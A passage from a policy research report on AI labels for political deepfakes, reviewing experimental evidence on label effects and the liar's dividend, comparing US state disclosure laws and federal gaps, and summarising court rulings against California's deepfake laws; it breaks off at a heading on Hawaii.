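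A simplified version of their model shows when that happens. Suppose a share p of headlines is true, and fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines and tag every false one they examine. The chance that an untagged headline is true is then p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)). If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers examine half, they tag 25 of every 100 headlines, and 50 of the other 75 are true. A reader who knows this should raise her belief that an untagged headline is true from 50% to 67%.

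That reader reasons correctly, and her belief is wrong only if she overestimates c, the share of headlines that fact-checkers examine. If they examine one in ten, just 53% of the untagged headlines are true, and she trusts them far too much.

People would be right to trust unlabelled material if every deepfake carried a label, but campaigns that want to deceive voters can leave the label off. A voter who has heard that state law requires labels may assume that nearly all campaigns comply, and so trust unlabelled material too much.

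In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether tagging some false headlines makes untagged headlines seem more accurate. They asked 5,271 Americans to judge 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried Facebook's tag at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants rated 18.7% of the tagged headlines accurate, compared with 22.0% of false headlines in the group that saw no tags. Ratings of untagged headlines rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.9% for false headlines and from 53.0% to 54.2% for true ones. These rises are small, but they are about a third the size of the tag's intended effect, which was a drop of only 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers asked some of the participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified the headline.

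The second experiment asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much blunter warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Willingness to share false headlines was 29.8% when none were stamped. When some were stamped, it was 16.1% for those with the stamp and 36.2% for those without it. The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so participants had more reason to infer that an unstamped headline was true than they would in an ordinary feed.

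A third group in that experiment also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. A missing stamp now meant only that nobody had checked the headline, and the implied truth effect disappeared, as the model predicts. The nearest equivalent for video is a mark on authentic footage, such as the "Captured with a camera" notice that YouTube already shows when a file's signed record of its origin confirms that it was filmed with one.

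### Tests with AI labels

Researchers have since looked for the same effect with AI labels. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, one group saw labels on only some images, while another saw the same images with no labels. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 SD (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the 0.27 SD by which labels lowered belief in the images that carried them.

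Most of the rise in belief seems to have gone to genuine images. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief rose by 0.024 for the genuine news photographs and by 0.011 for the unlabelled AI images. The second increase could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two could also be due to chance, so this is only a hint that the extra trust was well placed.

If labels lower belief in the deepfakes they reach by 0.27 SD and raise belief in the rest by 0.057 SD, total belief in deepfakes falls only when more than about 17% of them are labelled. With the smaller rise for AI images alone, the threshold is about 11%. Both are rough estimates that hold only if the rise stays the same size however rare labels are. It would probably shrink as labels became scarcer, which would lower the threshold.

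Two other studies of images had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content in political news posts seem more authentic. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 1,354 American and European participants judged 24 posts that paired a true or false claim with either a human-made or an AI-generated image. When the AI-generated images were labelled, participants were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

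A campaign can cut a genuine clip of a rival to reverse its meaning without needing an AI label. If voters come to treat AI as the sign of a dishonest ad, older tricks like this become a little more effective.

Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average sensitivity was 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels, on a measure where zero means guessing. But the design made this outcome likely, because exactly half of the AI images illustrated true claims. The labels therefore gave no information about whether a claim was true, and anyone who relied on them would be wrong about half the time. A label on a deepfake of a rival is a much better clue that something is false.

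Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on news headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images and text may affect people differently. A study could also miss a rise as small as the German one.

### Warning people about deepfakes in general

Most of the evidence for general scepticism comes from studies of warnings that deepfakes exist, whereas disclosure rules require disclaimers on individual ads. General warnings leave people to decide for themselves which videos to doubt, and they do this badly.

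Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British participants a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise among four genuine clips of him. Without a warning, 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary, about the same as the 34.1% in a group that saw only genuine clips. The researchers told a third group, of 365 people, that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake and asked which. Of these, 45% flagged more than one video and only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone, so nearly four in five flagged at least one genuine clip.

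Of those who named a single video, 39.3% chose correctly, which is better than the headline figure suggests and about twice the rate of random guessing. The words "at least one" also invited people to name several. Everyone asked to pick out fakes had first read the warning, so the experiment can't show how many of the false accusations the warning caused.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested how a warning affects belief in real and fake videos. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wants doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Some of the 1,396 participants saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was a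 deepfake by 0.5 points when it was one and by 0.73 points when it was real, so it did not help people tell the two apart.

Their second experiment used a real politician. In 2002 Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised in a debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers showed this footage to 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The share who correctly said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points.

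The Romney clip was easy to doubt because his position was unusual for a Republican, which is why the researchers chose it. The warning also appeared directly above the video, where many viewers would take it as a hint about that clip in particular. Hearing about deepfakes on the news a week earlier would probably have less effect on whether people believed any one video, although people hear such news repeatedly. In a rough search of five popular American news sites in 2021, Ternovski and colleagues found that 62.5% of the articles mentioning deepfakes used words such as "threat" or "danger".

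In experiments, labels on single items have not reduced trust in genuine material. The ChatGPT notice in the experiment by Wang and colleagues did not change general concern about misinformation. In the German study, people who had seen labels believed genuine photographs slightly more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no change in how often people accepted true claims shown with human-made images. But all three studies are short, and voters who see labelled ads every day for two months might come to treat them as a reminder that any video could be fake.

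Doubt about genuine images is also common without labels. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, many of the British adults who saw a real news agency photograph believed it was AI-generated. Those who thought so rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the labels in one group were always correct, yet 67.3% of that group said they had noticed AI images without one. The question was leading, but at least some of them must have mistaken human-made pictures for AI-generated ones.

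### When the label is on something true

A specific label can still reduce trust in genuine material if it is applied to that material. Altay and Gilardi tested this in two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 American and British participants. Labelling a headline AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling the headline false. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, and this assumption accounted for their distrust.

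Viewers can make the same mistake about campaign ads wherever a rule covers partial uses of AI. A Florida ad might combine genuine footage of an opponent's blunder with a synthetic narrator. The sponsor would have to disclose that AI made all or part of the ad, and viewers couldn't tell which part. Some would conclude that the blunder never happened. Nobody has tested such an ad, but the results for headlines suggest that people tend to assume the most AI involvement a label allows.

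Clark and Lewandowsky found that warnings only partly removed the influence of a fake confession. They also put warnings on genuine videos, in which the actor really spoke the words. Some participants read a false notice identifying the video as a deepfake. Participants rated these videos on the same scale, from −3 to +3.

| Genuine video and warning | People | Rating as a deepfake | Guilt rating | Judged guilty and cited the video |
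|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery confession, no warning | 39 | 0.33 | 2.18 | 35 |
| Bribery confession, generic warning | 39 | −0.18 | 1.49 | 32 |
| Bribery confession, false notice | 38 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 25 |
| Vegan influencer's confession, no warning | 60 | −0.60 | 2.00 | 50 |
| Vegan influencer's confession, false notice | 57 | −0.39 | 1.56 | 45 |

With the false notice, the share of viewers who judged John Carter guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. The notice helped the vegan influencer much less, and the small rise in suspicion of her video and the fall in her guilt rating could both be due to chance.

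The difference may be due to how the footage looked. Without a warning, viewers of the bribery clip rated the genuine version and the deepfake almost the same for fakeness (0.33 and 0.27), so the footage gave them little reason to reject a warning. Viewers of the influencer's genuine clip already leaned towards thinking it was real. If this explanation is right, false warnings will do more harm as synthetic video gets better, because viewers will be less able to tell from the footage that a warning is wrong.

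Sponsors have no reason to put an AI label on their own genuine attack footage. The risk of mislabelling comes from platforms that label uploads automatically, as Meta did when it labelled lightly edited photographs, and from anyone who can persuade a platform that an embarrassing video is fake.

### Denying a genuine recording

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", argued that false claims that a story is fake become more believable as deepfakes become more realistic, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Adam Rose, of a Stanford and University of Southern California project on data integrity, makes a broader version of the argument in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), describing people who spread fabrications to erode trust in real images.

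Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the narrower claim in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, then saw an invented response. In some versions, the politician called the story misinformation and stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to stand together. Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among people of different parties and worked better than an apology or silence.

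Denials helped politicians against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. They also did not lower people's general trust in the media, so a politician can benefit from a denial without making the public more cynical overall.

The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues ran their surveys before convincing video generators were widely available, when most people had good reason to think footage of a politician was real. The source of the denial probably matters too. The politicians in their surveys had an obvious motive to lie, whereas the false notice about John Carter seemed to come from a platform, and it weakened even a filmed confession.

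No experiment has shown that labelling rules increase the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing real recordings as fake. The rules could increase it by reminding voters that deepfakes are common. They could also reduce it, because if voters expect synthetic ads to carry a label, a politician who calls an unlabelled recording fake has to explain why it has no label. But voters who take a missing label as a sign that a recording is real would also be more likely to believe unlabelled deepfakes, so the rules could hardly have one effect without the other.

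Settling the question would take an experiment in which some people see a feed with labelled ads and others see the same feed without labels. Everyone would then watch a genuine recording of a scandal, and half would also see the politician claim that AI made it. Researchers could then test whether the denial saves more support among people who had seen labels.

### Whether more doubt is a loss

Whether extra suspicion of videos helps viewers depends on how common deepfakes are. Lewis and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a video is fake when a viewer has judged it fake. Suppose a viewer correctly judges 65% of real videos and 65% of fake ones, which is roughly how well people do in the research Lewis and colleagues cite. If one video in 100 is fake, only about 2% of the videos she calls fake are deepfakes. That share rises to 32% if one video in five is fake, and to 65% if half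 are.

General doubt is therefore harmful where most material is genuine, as in ordinary news. People already doubt such news too much. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a review of 67 papers which found that people were more likely to doubt trustworthy news than to believe false news. Pennycook and colleagues' control group accepted barely more than half of the true headlines.

Suspicion is more justified for attack ads, because their sponsors have a motive to deceive and a growing number of the clips are synthetic. Voters who can't tell whether a clip is real, and can't check, are right to say so. In the essential oils experiment, people who were warned and saw the deepfake ended up near the middle of the scale, which is a defensible answer for people who couldn't tell whether it was real.

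Among the Romney viewers, by contrast, the warning reduced the undecided share from 45.9% to 40.6%, while more people became convinced that genuine footage was fake. Some viewers went from being undecided to holding a false belief rather than becoming more cautious, and they ended the survey knowing less about a politician's record than if nobody had warned them.

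## What US law requires of AI-generated political ads

No federal law requires an AI label on political ads, so any requirement comes from state law. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. According to Langehennig's article for the Kansas Press Association, 28 of them required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

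Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) counted 21 states with such laws in January 2025 and 28 that July, and its *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* still listed 28 in January 2026. Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana have since added laws, which would explain the rise to 31 if both organisations count in the same way. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states but lists four with bans instead of three, adding Oregon.

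The total has probably changed little by December 2026, since Langehennig was still using the June figure in October and most legislatures finish their regular sessions by summer. Fewer laws are in force, because courts have permanently blocked laws in California and Hawaii. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* put the number at 29 in August. By then Hawaii had passed a replacement that prohibits deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. California still has a disclosure rule for campaign committees, AB 2355, which the rulings did not strike down.

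### Four states' laws

The laws of California, Michigan, New York and Minnesota cover most of the range of state rules. Michigan has two laws, one in its campaign finance act and one in its election code. The penalties given here are the maximum for a first offence.

| Law | What it covers | Knowledge or intent | Period | Required label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2355 | Committees' ads with realistic AI media, or media that AI altered enough to change its meaning | None | All year | "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" | $5,000 |
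| Michigan, campaign finance act | Any paid ad with media made "in whole or substantially" with AI | None | All year | A statement that AI generated the ad in whole or substantially | $250 |
| Michigan, election code | AI media that falsely shows a person's speech or conduct | Knows it is false, and intends to harm a candidate and deceive voters | 90 days before an election | A statement that the media "has been manipulated" and the speech or conduct "did not occur" | 90 days in jail and $500 |
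| New York | Realistic media showing "a scenario that did not actually occur" | "Actual knowledge" | All year | "This [image, video or audio] has been manipulated" | Court order and legal costs |
| Minnesota | Realistic fakes of a person's speech or conduct, without consent | Knows or recklessly disregards that it is fake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting starts | No label makes it lawful | 90 days in jail or $1,000, or both, and loss of the nomination or office |

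### What sets off the duty

Michigan's first law requires a label on any paid ad with images, audio or video generated wholly or substantially by AI. Under the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, the ad needs a label even if the material deceives no one. Most states, including Florida, require a label only on deceptive material.

Michigan's second law, in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, is one of these narrower rules. It makes distributing a deepfake a crime unless the video carries the longer disclaimer that Brennen's team tested. On its own, it would let a campaign use a synthetic narrator for a fair script without a label, but the first law requires a label if the ad is paid. A campaign that runs a deepfake shortly before an election has to satisfy both laws, which is why the synthetic Dana Nessel recites two sentences, one about AI and one stating that the speech and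 conduct did not occur.

The California and New York rules apply even if the ad doesn't show a real person. A realistic AI video of a riot that never happened would need a label in both states. Minnesota's ban and Michigan's election code wouldn't cover the video unless it showed someone recognisable.

New York's law also covers the widest range of tools. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, includes media altered with any software, so the law still applies if a campaign edits a photograph by hand. Minnesota bans fakes made by "technical means" but allows a human impersonator. California excludes cropping, colour edits and cosmetic changes, so campaigns there shouldn't have the complaint that photographers had about Meta's label.

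The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) requires a label on media that AI created entirely if it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". Listeners may well take a synthetic narrator for a human being, even if the voice impersonates nobody in particular. The bill does not address this harmless use, so it is unclear whether a synthetic narrator needs a label.

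### Intent and timing

Proving a breach of Michigan's election code requires showing that the person knew the media was false, distributed it within 90 days of an election, and intended it both to harm a candidate and to change votes by making people believe the depicted event happened. The harm and the change in votes must also have been reasonably likely. A sponsor can argue that it expected viewers to recognize the media as a joke. Alabama's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has nearly the same tests.

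The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* requires much less. A sponsor can violate it by being reckless about whether a video is fake, without meaning to deceive anyone. The law also requires intent to "influence the result of an election," but nearly every campaign ad is made with that intent. Maryland's ban, which applies all year, requires actual or intended harm to a voter, but legislators did not define harm.

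States that limit their rules to a period before an election most often choose 90 days. Texas uses 30 days. Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. Even if Georgia had adopted a 90-day rule, it would not have covered the Collins video, which appeared a year before the general election and about six months before the primary.

The experiment with fake speeches by Pelosi and Buma gives some support for these windows. Most of the damage was gone within days, so a deepfake is most likely to affect votes if it is shown in the last weeks before an election. But a campaign can use a deepfake to introduce an unknown opponent in the spring, then run ordinary ads on the same theme until November, and no experiment has followed voters for that long.

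### How the required labels compare with the tested ones

Most of the required disclaimers are process labels. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes the usual requirement as an audio or visual notice that the content is AI-generated, and California's sentence and Michigan's first statement fit that description. In Wittenberg and colleagues' October experiment, the label closest to these disclaimers, "AI-Generated", lowered belief only about half as much as "Manipulated".

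New York's label, which doesn't mention AI, resembles "Manipulated". It may therefore correct beliefs better but leave viewers thinking of ordinary video editing.

Michigan's election code and the laws of Alabama and Vermont go further by requiring sponsors to state that the speech or conduct did not occur. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *Political Advertising Refresher, PB-19 Forms & Vermont’s New Synthetic Media Disclosure Law* reproduces Vermont's required sentence, which applies in the 90 days before an election. This wording is closer to a harm label and tells viewers what they most need to know. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test a statement this direct, but the closest message they tested, which combined an AI disclosure with a warning, worked better than either message alone.

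In April 2025, before Vermont's legislators passed the law, Kuckuk (2025) of NCSL testified to them that research had found that labels have small effects, that their wording matters, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it.

Rules on the size and duration of the notice vary with the sponsor and the medium. In California, an outside group's video must show the notice in white type on a solid black band across the bottom third or quarter of the screen. The band must stay up for at least five seconds in an ad of 30 seconds or less and at least ten seconds in a longer one. The eight-word notice takes two seconds to read at four words a second. A candidate's own television ad must show the text for only four seconds and doesn't need the black band.

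Capital letters in outside groups' disclaimers must be 4% of the screen's height, which is easy to read on a television. On a phone about seven centimetres wide and held upright, a widescreen video is roughly four centimetres tall, so the capitals would be about 1.6 millimetres high, the size of 6-point print. The consultants' association found that many viewers missed small disclaimers.

California's rules have two further gaps online. An outside group that posts a synthetic image from its own social media account may put the notice in its profile's header photo, which people scrolling past the image in their feeds will not see. AI tools also make it easier to produce social media ads whose only expense is staff time, and the display rules exempt such ads from outside groups unless the group created the account only for political advertising.

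Michigan's rules come closer to what the attention research supports. The state's campaign finance act requires the notice to be spoken and shown on screen, in letters at least as large as most of the ad's other text. Its election code requires the disclaimer to stay up for the whole video, which gives viewers much longer than they need to read its 17 words. If the sponsor edited an existing recording, the ad must also cite the original.

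Colorado and Washington also require disclosure in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside it. Colorado's must include the disclosure statement, the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. Voters watching the ad don't see this information. It can help a reporter or investigator trace a fake, but platforms often strip metadata from files that users upload.

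### Who has to comply, and what happens if they don't

California requires labels from committees, the organisations that raise and spend campaign money. The requirement does not apply to individual citizens, according to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*. Fans who made AI videos for Spencer Pratt's campaign in Los Angeles would therefore not have to label them unless their spending made them a committee. Michigan's campaign finance act covers any person or group that creates an ad or is the first to publish it. Minnesota's ban covers anyone who shares a deepfake, so in principle a voter who reposts one to hurt a candidate could commit a crime.

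New York's law and Michigan's campaign finance act exempt satire and parody. The relevant sections of Minnesota's law and Michigan's election code do not, but they apply only if a reasonable person would take the fake for real, which should exclude obvious jokes. News programmes may usually show a deepfake if they make clear that it is false or doubtful. Minnesota's section has no news exemption, although a journalist who showed a fake to expose it would probably lack the required intent to influence the election.

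A 2026 cartoon raised the question of how far New York's exemption extends. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, posted an AI video in the style of *South Park* in which Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defend higher energy bills. The pictures were clearly not real footage, but AI had cloned both voices, and neither politician had said the words. According to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), the campaign called the video satire that needed no disclaimer, then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post after the magazine asked about it. The tag didn't use the statutory wording and wasn't in the video.

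Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told the magazine that an average viewer could reasonably think the cartoon used genuine audio, and that calling something a parody doesn't make it one. The statute gives her argument some support, because it covers media that is "visually or audibly" indistinguishable from reality. No judge had yet interpreted the statute.

The remedies differ most in speed. A candidate who appears in an unlabelled New York deepfake can apply for a court order, and the court gives the case priority. If an election is approaching, the judge must grant temporary relief when the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and a workable remedy exists. Michigan's election code allows the depicted person, the attorney general and groups that represent voters to sue, but none of them may seek a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case is pending), so a deepfake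 released there in late October could run until the election.

Some states allow much heavier punishment. Louisiana allows up to two years in prison, and Maryland up to five. In Minnesota, a convicted candidate for state or local office forfeits the nomination or the office. In July 2026, a member of the New York State Assembly proposed replacing the state's labelling requirement with a ban. The bill, *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026), would add a penalty of up to $10,000 per offence plus three times the cost of making and promoting the deepfake. A fine tied to spending would be harder for a rich campaign to treat as a running cost.

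### One ad under all four

Suppose a state senate candidate pays for a 30-second television ad a week before the election. The ad shows a photograph of her opponent while a clone of his voice, which her campaign made without his consent, reads five of his old social media posts word for word. He wrote the posts but never read them aloud.

In California the ad needs a label because AI created the entire recording and a reasonable listener would think it authentic. Under the law's definition, the accuracy of the words would matter only if AI had altered existing material, where the test is whether the change gives people a "fundamentally different understanding".

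Michigan's campaign finance act also requires a label, because the voice is synthetic. The election code is harder to apply because it covers "speech or conduct in which the depicted individual did not in fact engage". If "speech" includes writing, the opponent did engage in it and the law does not apply. If it means only speaking aloud, the recording is false, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the candidate meant to win votes by making people believe her opponent had spoken the posts, when her argument against him is that he wrote them.

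New York's wording covers the ad more clearly. The ad depicts a man reading his posts, which the campaign knows never happened. The campaign therefore has to add the notice that the media "has been manipulated", or the opponent can ask a court to stop the ad.

Minnesota's definition of a deepfake has the same ambiguity about "speech" as Michigan's election code, but the consequences are far more serious. If posts don't count as speech, the ad is lawful without a label. If the recording is false speech, the ad is a crime, because the candidate knows it is synthetic and wants it to hurt her opponent. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* interprets the ban as applying with or without disclosure. The candidate could argue that a large label stops a reasonable person from believing the recording, so it doesn't meet the definition, but she could lose her seat if that argument failed.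 She could avoid the problem by having an actor imitate the opponent's voice.

The ad also shows a weakness in the strongest disclaimers. To be safe in Michigan, the candidate might add the statement that the "speech or conduct" did not occur. Some viewers would then wrongly conclude that her opponent never wrote the posts, so a label that corrects false beliefs about invented quotations would create one about a genuine quotation.

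Real ads tend to be less clear-cut. The March 2026 video in which a synthetic James Talarico recites his old posts also added interjections, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*. If he never wrote or said one of them, the sponsor can't defend that part as a repetition of his own words, which is its best defence in Minnesota and under Michigan's election code.

### How little federal law covers

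The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has the most obvious responsibility for AI-generated political ads. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write rules on deepfakes. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the commissioners declined on September 19, 2024, and instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that existing law on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used.

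That law is narrow. One part bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak or act for another candidate or party in a damaging way. The other bars people from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. Neither part requires a label. The first doesn't cover independent groups, and it probably wouldn't cover the Collins video either, since Collins's own campaign posted it and did not pretend that Ossoff's campaign had. The interpretive rule, by its own terms, creates no rights or duties (FEC, 2024).

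In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, considered requiring labels for AI-generated content in television and radio ads. The proposal would not have covered ads that run only online. Both Republican commissioners opposed it, and one of them, Brendan Carr, called it "a recipe for chaos", according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), Carr linked the plan to lobbying by the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls on political speech so close to an election.

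The law firm Pillsbury also warned that the rule would cover any use of AI, while most state laws cover only deceptive uses, so some ads would need two different notices and voters might be more confused. The FCC had not adopted the proposal by the time Carr became its chairman, and in June 2026 Wiley wrote that federal law still did not regulate these ads.

Congress has not passed a law on AI-generated political ads. A 2023 bill, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, would have made it a crime to distribute paid political messages with deceptive AI audio, with up to two years in prison, according to NCSL, but it did not become law. The Take It Down Act, Congress's first law on AI deepfakes, covers intimate images shared without consent. Before the November 2026 election, House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won the House.

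### Whether state rules reach federal candidates

The ads that drew the most attention in 2026 were about U.S. Senate races, where state rules are weakest. Federal campaign finance law overrides some state regulation of federal races. Elias Law Group, which advises Democratic campaigns, sees "material questions" about whether federal law overrides Michigan's two AI laws in those races.

States differ on whether their label rules cover federal candidates. Louisiana's 2026 law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no label under it. Michigan's campaign finance act includes ads about candidates for "federal, state, or local office", but the state's Department of State told Bridge Michigan that it does not apply the label rule to federal candidates, because another part of the act excludes them from its definition of a candidate. Officials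 were still considering whether the rule might cover other groups that spend money on federal races.

Minnesota's ban covers deepfakes of federal candidates, but its penalty of losing office applies only to candidates for state and local posts. Texas law gave Talarico little protection because the state's ban covers only the last 30 days before an election, and the March video appeared about eight months before the general election.

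### What broadcasters may and may not do

Federal law often forbids television stations from blocking an unlabelled deepfake in a political ad. Section 315 of the Communications Act bars stations and cable operators from censoring an ad that a legally qualified candidate or the candidate's campaign has paid for and that counts as a "use" of the station, which broadly means that the candidate can be seen or heard in it. Because stations can't refuse or edit these ads, they are not liable for their content. If the state senate candidate in the example appears on screen to approve her message, the station has to run the ad as she delivered it, including the false voice.

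State legislators have written their laws to avoid conflicts with federal law. Minnesota exempts broadcasters that federal law requires to air a candidate's deepfake. New York does not require anyone to label or cancel an ad if doing so would conflict with federal law. The campaign is still responsible for labeling the ad.

The bar on censorship and the protection from liability do not cover ads from political action committees (PACs), parties and other outside groups. Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising* suggests that states may therefore be able to enforce disclosure requirements on these ads without conflicting with Section 315. A station can reject an outside group's deepfake, and it risks a defamation claim if it runs one.

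Many states also exempt stations that are paid to air an ad but did not make it, though some of these exemptions have conditions. In New York, a station must show that its disclaimer requirements are consistent with the law and that it gave them to the advertiser, according to Broadcast Law Blog. Unlike broadcasters, online platforms have no federal duty to carry candidates' ads unchanged, and most large platforms have their own labelling rules.

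### The campaign to override state AI laws

Since 2025 some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. That year's budget bill included a clause barring states from regulating AI models for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order seeking to limit state AI rules. The next day, Carr said the FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules (Roy 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). That plan concerned AI models, not the ads people make with them.

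The same distinction limits a draft bill from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A disclosure rule for campaigns would probably survive because it regulates how people use AI. If a state tried to make AI companies build labels into their tools, a court would have to decide whether that counts as regulating development.

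That same month, the White House was negotiating a wider deal that would block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital copies of people's voices and faces. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that free speech groups objected. Whether such a deal affected election rules would depend on its exceptions. The federal protection for voices and faces might replace part of what the states lost, but a right to sue over a cloned voice would not give viewers a notice while the ad is running.

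The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested each of these federal moves since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On that view, only an act of Congress could displace the state rules on political deepfakes.

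## How courts have treated the rules

So far, federal judges have done more than Congress to limit state rules on AI in political ads. They have ruled against two California laws and one Hawaii law. Minnesota's ban is still in force, mainly because of who challenged it and when. The challengers in these cases were satirists, a state legislator and social media companies. No judge has yet ruled on a campaign that invented an opponent's words, as the Collins campaign did with Ossoff.

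### The tests a rule has to pass

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than any other kind. If a law regulates speech based on topic or message, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Showing that the alternatives would be slower or more expensive isn't enough.

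Label rules also raise the problem of compelled speech. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to leave things out, so a state needs a strong reason to make people add words to their own message.

Courts are more lenient with some disclosure rules. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, a state can make businesses include plain, uncontroversial facts in their ads unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. For "paid for by" lines on election ads, courts apply exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial link between the disclosure and an important public interest. Much of the argument over AI labels is about which test applies.

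### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. The imitation says she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk reshared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called Musk's post misleading and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued the same day.

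AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, mainly in the 120 days before an election. Satirists could publish such fakes only with a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Anyone who received an illegal fake could sue.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law punished fakes that hurt candidates while ignoring those that flattered them. He also found that the state had failed to show that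 defamation suits, fact-checking and public education would not work, and that the law was too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million California users to remove some election deepfakes and label others, and to answer users' reports within 36 hours. In the same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, overrides AB 2655. He did not rule on the free speech claims.

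California has appealed, arguing that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no choice about what to remove or label. X Corp. replies in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Section 230 exists to stop governments from taking that choice away. The outcome won't affect labels that campaigns put on their own ads, because Section 230 doesn't protect speakers from liability for their own words. It could still matter a great deal for voters, because most experiments that found labels reduce belief, including those by Wittenberg and colleagues, tested notices that looked like a platform's warning. If Mendez is right, states can't require platforms to add such notices to users' posts.

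### Hawaii's label rule

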